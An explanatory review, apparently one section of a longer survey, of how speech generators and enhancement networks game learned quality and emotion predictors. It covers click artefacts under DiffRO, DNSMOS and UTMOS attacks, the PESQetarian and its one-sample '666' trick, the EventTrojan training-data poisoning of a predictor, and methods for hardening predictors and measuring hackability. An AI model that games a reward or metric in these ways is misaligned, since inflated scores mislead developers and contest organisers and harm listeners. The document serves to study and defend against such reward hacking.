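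The clicks are audible and harmful, so they are "perceptually meaningless" only in that they are irrelevant to emotion. Wang and colleagues published audio samples, but they did not publish a count of the clicks or reward scores for the four versions. Readers therefore have to rely on their account of how common the clicks were and how much they raised the reward.

To address this, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the recogniser on the 10,000 human-labelled recordings. They added label smoothing to the usual training to reduce overconfidence, energy-adaptive mixup to make the decision boundaries less brittle, and adversarial training to make the recogniser less sensitive to small perturbations.

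### Label smoothing

An ordinary training label gives the correct emotion a probability of 1 and every other emotion 0, so training keeps pushing the recogniser towards complete certainty. Many recordings don't justify that, since a voice can sound both angry and afraid. Label smoothing replaces the label *y* with a softer one:

*y*′ₖ = (1 − *ε*) · *y*ₖ + *ε* / *K*

Here *k* stands for one of the *K* emotions, and *ε* sets how much to reduce the target's certainty. Wang and colleagues set *ε* to 0.1, so with five emotions, the target for an angry recording becomes 0.92 for anger and 0.02 for each of the others.

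Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* why this limits confidence. A classifier gives each class a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. With ordinary labels, the training loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead over the others grows. Smoothing adds a penalty proportional to the lead, so the loss is lowest at a finite lead. For five emotions and an *ε* of 0.1, that lead is the natural logarithm of 46, or about 3.8, which gives the correct emotion a probability of 92 per cent.

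This also affects the generator, because its reward is the negative of the recogniser's training loss. Suppose the generator raises the recogniser's probability for anger from 92 to 99 per cent, and the other four emotions share the rest equally. A plain log-probability reward rises from −0.08 to −0.01, while a reward with smoothed labels falls from −0.39 to −0.49. With smoothed labels, adding clicks to push the probability above 92 per cent therefore lowers the reward, although clicks may still raise it up to that point.

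Label smoothing may do little to remove the errors themselves. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on small images, a standard gradient attack fooled an ordinary network every time, while a network trained with smoothed labels still classified about 75 per cent of the altered images correctly. An attack that chose its starting points more carefully cut this to 0.15 per cent. Fu and colleagues used a smoothing strength, *ε*, of 0.9 for these tests and saw marked protection against the standard attack only above 0.3. *RRPO* uses 0.1, which probably offers little protection against that attack.

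### Energy-adaptive mixup

A recogniser has a brittle decision boundary where a slight change in the sound flips its answer from one emotion to another. Mixup is a way to smooth such boundaries by training on blends of two recordings, with labels blended in the same proportion. *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting* (2020) applied it to spectrograms of emotional speech:

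new input = *a* · *x*ᵢ + (1 − *a*) · *x*ⱼ

new label = *a* · *y*ᵢ + (1 − *a*) · *y*ⱼ

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. A blend of 70 per cent angry speech and 30 per cent sad speech gets a label of 70 per cent anger and 30 per cent sadness, so the recogniser learns to change its answer gradually.

Energy-adaptive mixup instead lays a piece of one recording over part of another. For each recording *i* in a training batch, the procedure is:

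1. Pick another recording *j* from the batch at random.
2. Pick a random length, at most half that of *i*, and cut a segment of this length from a random place in each recording.
3. Pick a random level difference in decibels, and scale the segment from *j* until its energy differs from that of *i*'s segment by this amount.
4. Add the scaled segment to *i* at the place where *i*'s own segment lies.
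5. In the training loss, give *j*'s emotion a weight of *λ* and *i*'s emotion a weight of 1 − *λ*.

The weight depends on how much of the recording the added segment covers and how strong it is:

*λ* = (segment length / length of *i*) · *E*ⱼ / (*E*ᵢ + *E*ⱼ)

where *E*ᵢ and *E*ⱼ are the energies of the two segments after scaling. If a 1.5-second piece of sad speech overlaps a four-second angry recording at equal energy, *λ* is 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.19. The recogniser should then answer 81 per cent anger and 19 per cent sadness.

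*Multi-Loss Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, let the added segment be anything from 5 dB stronger to 10 dB weaker. Within that range *λ* stays below 0.39, so the first recording's emotion always dominates. The paper also compared this weighting with an older one based on length alone. Taking energy into account raised accuracy on a standard English test by 0.05 to 0.8 percentage points, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the mixing.

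The companion paper mixes waveforms, whereas *RRPO* mixes the recogniser's low-level features. "Energy" in *RRPO* is therefore the mean square of the feature values, which may not correspond to the loudness of the sound.

The rule seems well suited to clicks, though Wang and colleagues don't make this argument. A click that lasts one 40-millisecond speech token fills 1 per cent of a four-second clip, and the mixing weights train the recogniser to hardly change its output for a sound that short. However, the added segments come from recordings of real speech, so this training may never include an artificial click.

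### Adversarial training on embeddings

The recogniser's encoder turns a recording into embeddings, which are lists of numbers from which the final layers predict the emotion. Wang and colleagues perturb these numbers rather than the audio. If *h* is the embedding and *g* is the gradient of the recogniser's loss with respect to *h*, the perturbation is

*δ* = 0.5 · *g* / ‖*g*‖₂

where ‖*g*‖₂ is the gradient's length. The perturbation therefore always has a length of 0.5 and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Wang and colleagues compute the loss again at *h* + *δ* and train the recogniser to reduce

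loss at *h* + 0.5 · loss at (*h* + *δ*)

The recogniser thus learns to identify the emotion correctly even after the small change that most disrupts it. The generator's reward is the negative of this whole sum, so it should also favour speech whose emotion remains recognisable after that change.

Lin, Tseng and Tsao used altered waveforms in their earlier repair of DNSMOS. Wang and colleagues altered embeddings instead, because they wanted to work on the recogniser's representation of emotion rather than on acoustic detail. The drawback is that a generator changes the embedding only indirectly, through the recogniser's input. If a click moves the embedding by much more than 0.5, training on shifts of 0.5 may not protect against it. Wang and colleagues don't report how far clicks move the embeddings.

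Later work by Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, suggests that this movement matters a great deal. They point out that an attack can't change a classifier's answer if it moves the representation by less than its distance from the decision boundary. They attacked classifiers of emotion, speakers, keywords and spoken commands. Training the encoder so that its representations moved less raised accuracy under attack by an average of 46.4 percentage points. Training only the final classifier on adversarial recordings then added another six or seven points. Their method differs from that of *RRPO*, but their results suggest that an unstable encoder can remain easy to attack even when the layers after it are well trained.

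### What listeners heard

Wang and colleagues had each version of the system read 50 new sentences, ten for each emotion. Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated the clips from 1 to 5 for emotional expression and for naturalness, which included pronunciation. The table gives the average ratings with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Version | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
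| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| DiffRO with the plain reward | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| DiffRO with the hardened reward (*RRPO*) | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

The generator trained with the plain reward learned some real expression along with the clicks, since listeners heard clearly more emotion in its speech than in the base system's.

The damage to naturalness is less certain than the paper's wording implies. Wang and colleagues call the plain-reward system's rating "substantially lower" than that of supervised fine-tuning, but the difference is 0.11 points. The intervals for the first three versions overlap (3.59 to 3.71 for the base system, 3.65 to 3.79 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.48 to 3.74 for the plain reward).

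Overlap alone doesn't settle the matter. Statistics Done Wrong's *When differences in significance aren’t significant differences* warns that two values can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. A better check is the interval for the difference itself. If the ratings of different versions are independent, its margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

| Comparison | Difference in emotion | Difference in naturalness |
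|---|---|---|
| Plain reward minus supervised fine-tuning | +0.13 ± 0.13 | −0.11 ± 0.15 |
| Hardened reward minus plain reward | +0.13 ± 0.14 | +0.20 ± 0.16 |
| Hardened reward minus supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 ± 0.10 | +0.09 ± 0.11 |

By this rough calculation, the fall in naturalness under the plain reward could be due to chance. The hardened reward produced more natural speech than the plain one, but the evidence doesn't establish that it produced more natural speech than supervised fine-tuning. The same people probably rated the same sentences from every version, so a paired analysis of the individual ratings could be more precise.

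The plain-reward system also has the widest interval for naturalness, about twice as wide as the base system's. This could be because the generator spoiled only some clips with clicks, or because listeners disagreed about how much the clicks mattered.

### Recognition accuracy and resistance

Wang and colleagues also tested the reward model by itself. They reason that a recogniser that does well on varied, unfamiliar recordings has learned what emotion really sounds like, which should make it harder to fool. They measured how often it named the right emotion in one English collection, IEMOCAP, and two Chinese ones, MER2023 and ESD, adding the techniques one at a time:

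| Reward model | IEMOCAP | MER2023 | ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| With mixup as well | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| With adversarial training as well | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

Mixup produced the largest single gain, 9.5 percentage points on ESD. Adversarial training helped on MER2023 but lowered the score by 1.1 points on IEMOCAP and 0.6 on ESD. The hardened model still did better than the plain one on all three datasets, including in English, although the fine-tuning had used only Mandarin.

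These figures measure recognition accuracy on recordings that weren't made to fool the recogniser. Wang and colleagues attribute the two small losses to a known trade-off between generalisation and adversarial robustness. But if a recogniser can become more robust while its accuracy falls, accuracy can't be used to measure robustness.

Mousavi and colleagues' three ordinary emotion recognisers were right on 67.5 to 71.2 per cent of IEMOCAP clips, about as accurate as the reward models in *RRPO*, but on only 0.8 to 1.3 per cent under attacks with a thousandth of the speech's energy. Hardening the most accurate of the three raised its accuracy under attack from 1.3 to 34.0 per cent and lowered its accuracy on unaltered speech from 71.2 to 67.7 per cent.

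A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could insert the same clicks into calm recordings and compare how much the plain and hardened models' anger scores rise. They could also run a gradient attack on each model and have people listen to the results. Without such tests, nobody knows whether the hardened recogniser resists clicks or whether the generator would have found another sound that fools it in a longer training run. Alavi and Williamson note that *RRPO* hardens its reward model in a single pass, so the recogniser isn't trained on any sounds the generator finds later.

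The comparison also lacks a reward model fine-tuned on the same recordings with ordinary labels and none of the three techniques. The plain model's 66.0 per cent on IEMOCAP matches the figure in the original DiffRO paper, so it is apparently the original recogniser, trained on emotion2vec's labels. The label smoothing row therefore reflects both softer labels and 10,000 new human judgements. Better labels alone might account for much of the improvement in accuracy and the listening test. Since only the fully hardened model was used to train a generator, the ratings can't be used to tell which technique helped.

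### One voice and one dataset

All the training recordings came from one male speaker. Wang and colleagues used the same 10,000 recordings for supervised fine-tuning, hardening the reward model and training the generator against it. They did this to keep the comparison consistent, and relied on the three techniques and the recogniser's earlier training to prevent overfitting.

Because of this reuse, the hardened reward model had human labels for the same voice it later scored. Its scores may be less reliable for a system that copies any voice from a short sample. The listening test used new sentences to guard against memorised text, but it didn't include other speakers. The gain on English recordings suggests that some of the improvement carries over, at least in recognition.

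The clicks may also depend on the other terms in the reward. The original DiffRO work on emotion also rewarded recognisable words and penalised drift from the starting model. The formulas in *RRPO* include neither term, although Wang and colleagues may have kept both in practice. In *HPRO*, Nie, Xing and colleagues (2026) built their own version of DiffRO, because its code is not public, and used it to train CosyVoice 2 with both terms. The word error rate was 4.35 per cent, compared with 5.42 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and the DNSMOS score was 3.73, compared with 3.63.

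When Nie and colleagues removed every reward for content from their own method, leaving only emotion to pursue, the error rate rose to 13.61 per cent and the speech scored worse on emotional similarity than the supervised version. Their imitation of DiffRO used a different reward model, and they ran no listening test on it. A click between words may not cause a recognition error, so their system could have produced clicks that these measures missed.

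## Why the speech gets worse

In *RRPO*, the plain emotion reward reduced the speech's naturalness so little that chance could explain the loss. The gap between a learned score and listeners' judgement was much wider in the UDASE task of the seventh CHiME challenge, a speech enhancement contest held in 2023. Teams had to remove noise from recordings of real dinner parties, for which no clean originals exist. A team from the University of Sheffield trained its system to raise the DNSMOS score for speech quality.

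The organisers, Leglaive, Fraticelli and colleagues (2024), in *Objective and subjective evaluation of speech enhancement methods in the UDASE task*, describe a listening test with 32 people, eight of whom rated each clip. Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues (2023), in *The University of Sheffield CHiME-7 UDASE Challenge Speech Enhancement System*, give the average ratings:

| System | DNSMOS overall | Listeners' overall rating |
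|---|---|---|
| University of Sheffield | 3.56 | 2.14 |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University and ByteDance | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Sogang University | 2.90 | 2.75 |
| Unprocessed recordings | 2.84 | 2.68 |
| Contest baseline | 2.84 | 2.45 |

The Sheffield system had the highest DNSMOS score and the lowest rating, half a point below the unprocessed recordings. Leglaive and colleagues think training on DNSMOS was probably the cause. The contest can't prove this, because the entries differed in many other ways. Sheffield, for example, did not train on the dinner-party recordings. The practice also doesn't always lead to poor results, since the winning team trained its system with a network that imitated PESQ or DNSMOS.

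Four premises together explain why it often might:

1. A quality predictor is reliable only for audio similar to its training data.
2. Some changes raise its score without pleasing listeners.
3. Training favours whichever of these changes raises the score most cheaply, and puts no limit on how audible the change may be.
4. Good speech makes up a tiny part of all possible audio, so most large changes to it sound worse.

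If all four are true, a generator trained long enough against a predictor will stop producing good speech while its score keeps rising.

### Scores for unfamiliar audio

Cooper and colleagues' predictor lost accuracy on Chinese speech, and later work found similar drops elsewhere. *ProxyMOS* (2026) reports that one predictor's rank correlation with listeners' ratings was 0.77 on enhanced recordings of real speakers and 0.47 on Russian text-to-speech. On the dinner-party recordings, DNSMOS's background noise score correlated at 0.73 with listeners' ratings, but its speech and overall quality scores correlated at 0.50 at most.

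A predictor is easier to exploit when it scores unfamiliar audio too high rather than too low, and Leglaive and colleagues found errors of this kind in DNSMOS. It gave pure white noise, which contains no speech, 2.86 for speech quality and 2.22 overall. On artificial mixtures, where the original recordings are available for comparison, it gave the Sheffield system's output 3.53 overall and the originals 2.91. Volunteers had recorded the originals at home, and some were not very clean, so the output may have deserved part of its higher score.

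### Bad speech that keeps a high score

Huang and Toda searched for similar errors in UTMOS, starting from good speech. They took 30 clips by 30 speakers, all with UTMOS scores between 4 and 5, and attacked each clip in two ways. The score-preserving attack tries to spoil the speech while keeping its score. It minimises

−‖*x* − *x*₀‖ + *λ* · |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*₀)|

where *x*₀ is the original, *x* the altered version and *g* the UTMOS score. The distance ‖*x* − *x*₀‖ stands in for lost quality. The attack therefore moves as far from the original as it can, and pays a penalty, weighted by *λ*, whenever the score changes.

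The quality-preserving attack swaps the two terms. It moves the score as far as it can and pays for distance from the original:

−|*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*₀)| + *λ* · ‖*x* − *x*₀‖

Both expressions are zero at the original and give the optimiser no direction to start in, so Huang and Toda added an offset of 0.0001. They ran each attack for 50 steps in three input spaces. The simplest was the waveform. The second was the mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands follow human hearing and which a vocoder called HiFi-GAN turned into audio. The third was the latent of EnCodec, a neural audio codec. Many text-to-speech systems end in a vocoder or a codec decoder, so changes in the last two spaces are closer to what a real generator could make.

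The score-preserving attack worked in all three spaces, greatly lowering PESQ while keeping UTMOS close to its starting value. In the spectrogram and codec spaces, quality fell gradually while the score stayed almost level, as long as *λ* was large enough. With a small *λ*, UTMOS fell too.

Huang and Toda relied on PESQ and their own listening to judge these clips, without a listener panel, and they heard severe degradation. PESQ is a reasonable substitute for a panel here because, in their listening test on the other attack, its scores correlated at 0.90 with listeners' ratings of single clips.

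These clips started too near the top of the scale to gain much, but the attack shows that UTMOS gives nearly the same score to clean speech and to badly damaged versions of it. An experiment by Ochiai and colleagues is better evidence that changes can raise a score without pleasing listeners. They raised four predictors' scores at once, and listeners heard no improvement.

The quality-preserving attack was much harder. Fourteen people rated ten clips from each version, with two settings of *λ* in each space:

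| Input space | Penalty for distance | UTMOS | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | – | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Waveform | Stronger | 3.12 | 3.61 |
| Waveform | Weaker | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Mel spectrogram | Stronger | 2.16 | 2.24 |
| Mel spectrogram | Weaker | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| Codec latent | Stronger | 2.01 | 3.50 |
| Codec latent | Weaker | 1.36 | 3.11 |

Listeners rated all six attacked versions clearly lower than the originals, so every attack that lowered the score was also audible. The attack on the codec latent came closest to lowering the score without an audible change.

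One likely reason the attacks differ is that far more changes make speech sound worse than leave it sounding just as good. The method may also have contributed, because it limited plain distance and did not hide its changes under the speech, whereas Qin and colleagues' attack did. Lin and colleagues' listeners rarely noticed the changes that fooled DNSMOS.

### What training finds when only the score counts

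The public version of DNSMOS did not supply gradients, so Close and colleagues at Sheffield trained a second network to imitate it and used that network's gradients. Their contest entry combined this with ordinary losses, which measure how far the output is from clean speech. When they removed those losses and trained only on the DNSMOS score for speech quality, the output scored 3.72, against 3.48 for the unprocessed recordings. When they listened to the output, they found it badly distorted, with "barely any of the original signal retained".

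When the same experiment targeted the overall DNSMOS score, the processed speech scored 2.70, below the 2.84 of the unprocessed recordings. The generator had presumably learned to fool the model imitating DNSMOS, but not DNSMOS itself.

Three of the same researchers then varied the weight of a predictor step by step. Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), in *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, built a new predictor on features from a speech recogniser. Its average correlation with listeners' ratings over three test sets was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for NISQA. They trained eleven versions of an enhancement network to minimise

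*α* · (spectral loss) + (1 − *α*) · (1 − *D*)²

where the spectral loss is the distance from the clean recording's spectrogram, and *D* is the predicted MOS divided by 5. With *α* = 1 the predictor plays no part, and with *α* = 0 nothing else counts.

| Audio | Predictor's score *D* | PESQ | Listeners' overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0.67 | 4.50 | – |
| Noisy input | 0.58 | 1.97 | 3.67 |
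| *α* = 1 | 0.65 | 2.99 | 4.42 |
| *α* = 0.9 | 0.68 | 2.93 | 4.25 |
| *α* = 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.65 | 3.63 |
| *α* = 0.1 | 0.76 | 2.37 | 3.94 |
| *α* = 0 | 0.88 | 1.43 | – |

With the predictor's score as its only training objective, the network produced sound that no longer resembled its input. A standard measure of intelligibility fell from 0.92 for the noisy recordings to 0.41 for the network's output. Yet the output's predicted score was 0.88, equivalent to a MOS of 4.4, compared with 3.35 for the clean recordings. The predictor failed in this way even though it was more accurate than NISQA on ordinary test recordings.

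Including even a small share of the spectral loss prevented the collapse, but the models trained with both losses added a speech-like sound in the first half second that was not in the input. Close and colleagues found the same sound in the output of all these models, and it grew stronger as the predictor's weight increased. They concluded that the predictor had learned to associate such a sound with high quality, and that the networks had learned to produce it.

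The position of the sound fits the idea that training favors the change that adds least to the spectral loss. Recordings in this collection usually begin with a short silence, where an extra sound doesn't interfere with any words. The spectral loss is averaged over the whole clip, so half a second of extra sound adds little to it. Close and colleagues mention the silence but don't make this argument about the loss.

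Sixteen people rated three clips from each version rated in the table. At *α* = 0.5, the enhanced speech did no better than the noisy input. Most of the loss was in the background noise ratings, which fell from 4.67 to 3.58, so listeners seem to have heard the added sound as part of the background. The ratings don't fall steadily, since the version with *α* = 0.1 did better than the one with 0.5. With three clips per version, that reversal may be due to the choice of clips.

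Reinforcement learning can also inflate scores. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026) used DNSMOS as the only reward for a speech enhancement system, and the score rose from 3.36 to about 3.59. The paper calls this increase implausible and attributes it to reward hacking. In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026), listeners preferred a system trained on DNSMOS, UTMOS and word accuracy together to systems trained on only one of them.

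When the score is the only objective, training puts no limit on how audible the changes to the audio can be. Adding a spectral loss sets only a loose limit, because the loss measures average numerical distance, and a listener may notice half a second of strange sound more than the average suggests.

### From harmless to harmful

Before their attacks, Huang and Toda added random noise in each of the three spaces, which provides a simple check on whether large changes usually make speech worse. PESQ fell in all three as the noise grew. In the listening test, the two attacks through HiFi-GAN received the lowest ratings of all six, although Huang and Toda had thought that HiFi-GAN, which learned from clean speech, might turn even a badly distorted spectrogram into clean speech.

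Training doesn't move at random, of course. A predictor is right about many things, and the first changes a generator learns may be real improvements, such as removing a hiss. As the speech gets better, fewer improvements remain. For a recording that is already as good as listeners could wish, every small change leaves their rating *f* about the same or lowers it. The predicted score *g* will rarely have its own peak at exactly the same place, so it can still rise. For a change of size *t* in the direction that raises *g* fastest,

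rise in *g* ≈ *a* · *t*

fall in *f* ≈ *b* · *t*²

where *a* is the slope of the predicted score and *b* describes how quickly quality falls away from its peak. Take invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.01 for *b*. A change of size 1 raises the score by 0.2 and costs 0.01 points in the ratings, which no listening test would detect. A change of size 10 raises the score by 2 points and costs a full point. One and the same error in the predictor can thus give harmless inflation at first and spoiled speech later.

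The formula treats listeners' ratings as perfectly smooth. They aren't, but some of the figures from Ochiai and colleagues still follow this pattern. They altered each clip at two strengths. For one contest entry, the stronger alteration increased the NISQA gain by about half, from 1.31 to 1.99 points, and the PESQ loss from 0.01 to 0.11. At both strengths, the effect on listeners was too small to distinguish from chance.

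The formula also suggests that good systems are most at risk of getting worse. A poor generator can raise its score by fixing real faults, but an excellent one has few left to fix, so it can gain mainly from the predictor's mistakes.

### If nobody can hear the change

If a generator raises its score with inaudible changes, its speech sounds exactly as it did before. The higher score still harms the people who use it to make decisions, and those decisions in turn harm listeners.

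According to Alavi and Williamson, developers use predictors to filter training data and to choose which saved version of a model to keep, and contest organisers use them to rank entries. An inflated score can lead to the wrong decision in any of these cases.

Ochiai and colleagues tested how their attack would change the rankings in the URGENT 2026 speech enhancement contest, which scored 24 entries on twelve measures in four groups. The four predictors they attacked made up one group. They replaced one entry at a time with its altered version and recalculated the ranking. An entry named "baird" rose from ninth to second in the predictors' group and from third to second overall. Another, from Alibaba, rose from fifth to third overall. These moves would push down teams whose speech hadn't changed. The MERL team's attack also raised scores on two of the four measures used in another contest.

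Even without an attack, predictors often fail to match listeners' judgments of which of two systems is better. *How Reliable Are Predicted MOS for Reproducing Human System-Level Preferences* (Kusunoki, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) compared predictors' preferences with listeners' for every pair of systems in two contests, counting a difference of up to 0.125 points as a tie. In a contest with 23 systems, the best of six predictors agreed with listeners on 76.8 per cent of pairs, UTMOS on 72.8 and DNSMOS on 52.9. On the CHiME-7 recordings, DNSMOS agreed on 30.8 per cent and UTMOS on 9.4.

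The four CHiME-7 systems and the unprocessed recordings form ten pairs, and DNSMOS put roughly seven of them in the wrong order. Going by the averages, Sheffield's system accounts for four of those errors, because DNSMOS scored it highest and listeners rated it lowest. UTMOS did even worse, although no entrant is known to have trained on it. A developer who trusted either score could easily have chosen the system that sounded worse.

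### A hand-written measure fails too

All the predictors so far are neural networks, so learning itself may be the cause. PESQ is a useful control because it was written by hand. It also compares the output with the clean original, so it should be harder to fool than a network that receives only the output.

de Oliveira, Welker and colleagues (2024), in *The PESQetarian*, trained one enhancement network with several different objectives. One version minimised the ordinary squared error between its output and the clean waveform. Another, which they named the PESQetarian, was trained only to raise PESQ, through a rewritten form of it that supplies gradients.

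| Audio | PESQ | POLQA | DNSMOS overall | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 2.69 | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 3.13 | 7.6% |
| PESQetarian | 3.82 | 1.46 | 2.06 | 8.5% |

The PESQetarian's output had a PESQ score of 3.82, which would have counted as state of the art on this test. On POLQA, the ITU's successor to PESQ, the same audio scored far below the noisy input. Ten audio experts rated ten clips from each version, and they rated the PESQetarian's output, which contained high-pitched artefacts, lowest, below even the unprocessed noisy input.

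Another version of the network was trained to raise PESQ while making the waveform as different as possible from the clean one. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of a clip, which produces a high score. de Oliveira and colleagues then tried the same trick without a network by replacing only the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666, on a scale where audio normally stays between −1 and 1. Average PESQ rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on the public leaderboard for this test in June 2024.

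They traced the effect to two steps in PESQ:

1. PESQ first brings the two recordings to the same level, so that a difference in volume doesn't count. To find the level, it adds up the squares of all the samples. The square of 666 is about 444,000, while the samples of a three-second clip with a typical amplitude of 0.05 add up to about 120. The click therefore dominates the total, and the adjustment makes the rest of the recording about 60 times quieter. PESQ then greatly underestimates how much noise there is.
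2. PESQ next cuts the recording into short windows that fade in from zero. The first sample gets multiplied by zero, so the click itself never counts as a fault.

The researchers fixed this by replacing the sum of squares with a figure based on the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which a single huge value hardly affects. The click had almost no effect on the repaired version, whose scores had a correlation of 0.973 with those of the original PESQ. The repair did not prevent the PESQetarian's high-pitched artefacts, which exploit some other weakness.

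### What learning adds to the problem

Optimising speech for any imperfect measure of quality can produce bad speech with a good score. This is known in economics as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people start to aim at it. Hand-written rules are also imperfect measures, so replacing a learned predictor with them would not remove the danger.

Learning does make the faults harder to find and repair. Anyone can read the steps of PESQ, and changing one calculation closed the loophole. Close and colleagues could not explain why DNSMOS gives high scores to ruined audio. They wrote that the reason "remains unknown" and suggested that the model's training data had included no such audio. A network learns to judge quality from examples, so its mistakes depend on which examples its developers collected.

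Learned predictors are also easier to optimise than PESQ, because a neural network usually provides its own exact gradient. PESQ contains steps with no usable gradient, so researchers have to train on a rewritten version, which introduces its own errors. When de Oliveira and colleagues optimised six clips directly, the rewritten score reached 4.40 but real PESQ reached only 3.76. For some clips, real PESQ eventually began to fall while the rewritten score was still rising.

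The lack of a clean original recording may matter more than either. The PESQetarian's output sounded dreadful, but a speech recogniser made hardly more errors on it than on the noisy input. PESQ compares the output with the clean recording, which apparently kept the words intact. Close, Hain and Goetze trained an enhancement network on a predictor alone, with nothing to tie its output to the input, and the words disappeared. The two experiments used different networks, so the comparison is loose. Some learned measures do use an original, so the lack of one isn't inherent to learning, but developers choose learned predictors largely because they need no original.

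### PESQ in small doses

Few developers train on PESQ alone. They usually add it to an ordinary loss with a small weight, hoping for a perceptual benefit without the artefacts. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether listeners notice the benefit, using two published enhancement systems trained on the same collection of noisy speech. The systems were evaluated on that collection's test recordings and on a harder, unfamiliar set.

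For the first system, SB-SGMSE+, they compared three versions with different weights on the rewritten form of PESQ. Twelve audio experts heard two versions of a clip at a time and chose the one that sounded better. The researchers turned the choices into a strength for each version, such that the chance of version A beating version B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. SI-SDR compares the energy of the speech in the output with that of everything else, in decibels:

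| Weight on PESQ | PESQ | POLQA | SI-SDR | Strength with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 4.32 | 19.4 dB | 0.534 |
| 0.0005 | 3.56 | 4.40 | 13.2 dB | 0.371 |
| 0.001 | 3.73 | 4.22 | 7.7 dB | 0.095 |

The measurements are for the familiar recordings, and the strengths cover both sets. By these figures, listeners would choose the version without PESQ over the middle one about 59 per cent of the time, and over the one with the larger weight about 85 per cent of the time. The version without PESQ and the middle one were nearly level on familiar recordings, where the middle one scored slightly higher on POLQA, but the version without PESQ did better on unfamiliar recordings. The small weight added 0.65 points to PESQ and did little harm, but it brought listeners no benefit. Doubling the weight made the speech clearly worse.

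The second system, SEMamba, learns from a network that predicts PESQ scores. Training with this network raised PESQ only slightly on familiar recordings, from 3.35 to 3.42, and lowered it on unfamiliar ones, from 2.21 to 2.16. The network had learned only from the familiar collection, and on the unfamiliar recordings it predicted a PESQ of 1.75 when the actual value was 2.16. Listeners again preferred the version trained without the network, by a margin that chance would produce about 3 per cent of the time.

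A developer who looked only at the usual measures could have missed all this. Enhancement papers often report PESQ beside three composite scores, for the speech, the background and the overall impression, and for SB-SGMSE+ all three were higher with PESQ in the loss than without it. But each composite is a weighted sum that includes PESQ. De Oliveira and colleagues found that PESQ accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in the speech score, 69 per cent in the background score and 91 per cent in the overall score. The four scores are therefore largely the same measurement, even though they look like independent confirmation of one another.

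## Measuring how easily a quality predictor is fooled

Developers who choose a quality predictor as a reward rarely know how easily a generator could fool it. According to Alavi and Williamson, developers choose a predictor based on its published correlation with listeners' ratings, its use in earlier papers or its inclusion in their software. None of these shows how far training could raise the score without improving the speech.

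Tests of accuracy don't measure how easily a predictor is fooled either. *From Scores to Preferences* (2025) tests reward models on pairs of recordings and counts how often each model gives the higher score to the one that listeners rated higher. Models that output a single number did best, with more than 74 per cent of pairs right, but every model did poorly when the two ratings were very close. That weakness matters in GRPO, which often compares outputs of nearly equal quality. Even a predictor that did well on all the test pairs could still give high scores to sounds that no ordinary recording contains.

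Attacks come closer to measuring how easily a predictor is fooled, but researchers have run them under different conditions. Lin, Tseng and Tsao aimed for a fixed DNSMOS score with a perturbation below −30 dB, while Huang and Toda put no limit on the size of their changes. In *EventTrojan*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2023) corrupted 3 per cent of a predictor's training data so that a brief dropout in the audio would later trigger a score the attacker had chosen. One predictor can therefore look more robust than another merely because the attack on it was weaker.

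Alavi and Williamson therefore tested four predictors in the same way. They measured each predictor's hackability, which is the share of clips on which an attacker of fixed strength raises the predictor's score while results on an independent panel of measures get worse.

### An attacker that sees only scores

The attacker is a small neural network that alters speech through EnCodec's latent. It treats each clip as follows:

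1. EnCodec's encoder turns the clip into its latent.
2. The attacker proposes one offset for each channel, in units of that channel's standard deviation, and applies it to every frame.
3. The procedure rescales the offsets to a root-mean-square size of 0.5, so a typical channel shifts by half a standard deviation.
4. EnCodec's decoder turns the altered latent back into audio, and the predictor scores it.

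Alavi and Williamson trained the attacker with GRPO, using eight proposals for each clip. After 2,000 updates, they tested it on 500 clips from the BVCC test set.

The attack is black-box, so the same procedure can be used on any predictor, and the rescaling keeps the changes the same size for each one. It is also fairly weak, because it uses a single set of offsets for the whole clip.

### What counts as a hack

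Let *x* be the original clip, *c* the same clip after a trip through the codec with no perturbation, and *y* the attacked version. The attack has hacked the predictor *R* on this clip if two conditions hold:

*R*(*y*) − *R*(*c*) > 0.3

at least one panel measure is worse for *y* than for *c* by more than a set margin

The panel has four measures, each of which compares a recording with the original:

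- ESTOI, an estimate of intelligibility, with a margin of 0.02
- SI-SDR, with a margin of 1 dB
- SpeechBERTScore, which compares the features that a speech network extracts from the two recordings
- the word error rate of a speech recogniser, Whisper, with its transcript of the original as the correct text

Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) had already looked for the same pattern in modern text-to-speech, in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*. According to Alavi and Williamson, that team diagnosed hacking when the optimised score rose while an independent panel's scores fell, but did not try to repair the predictor.

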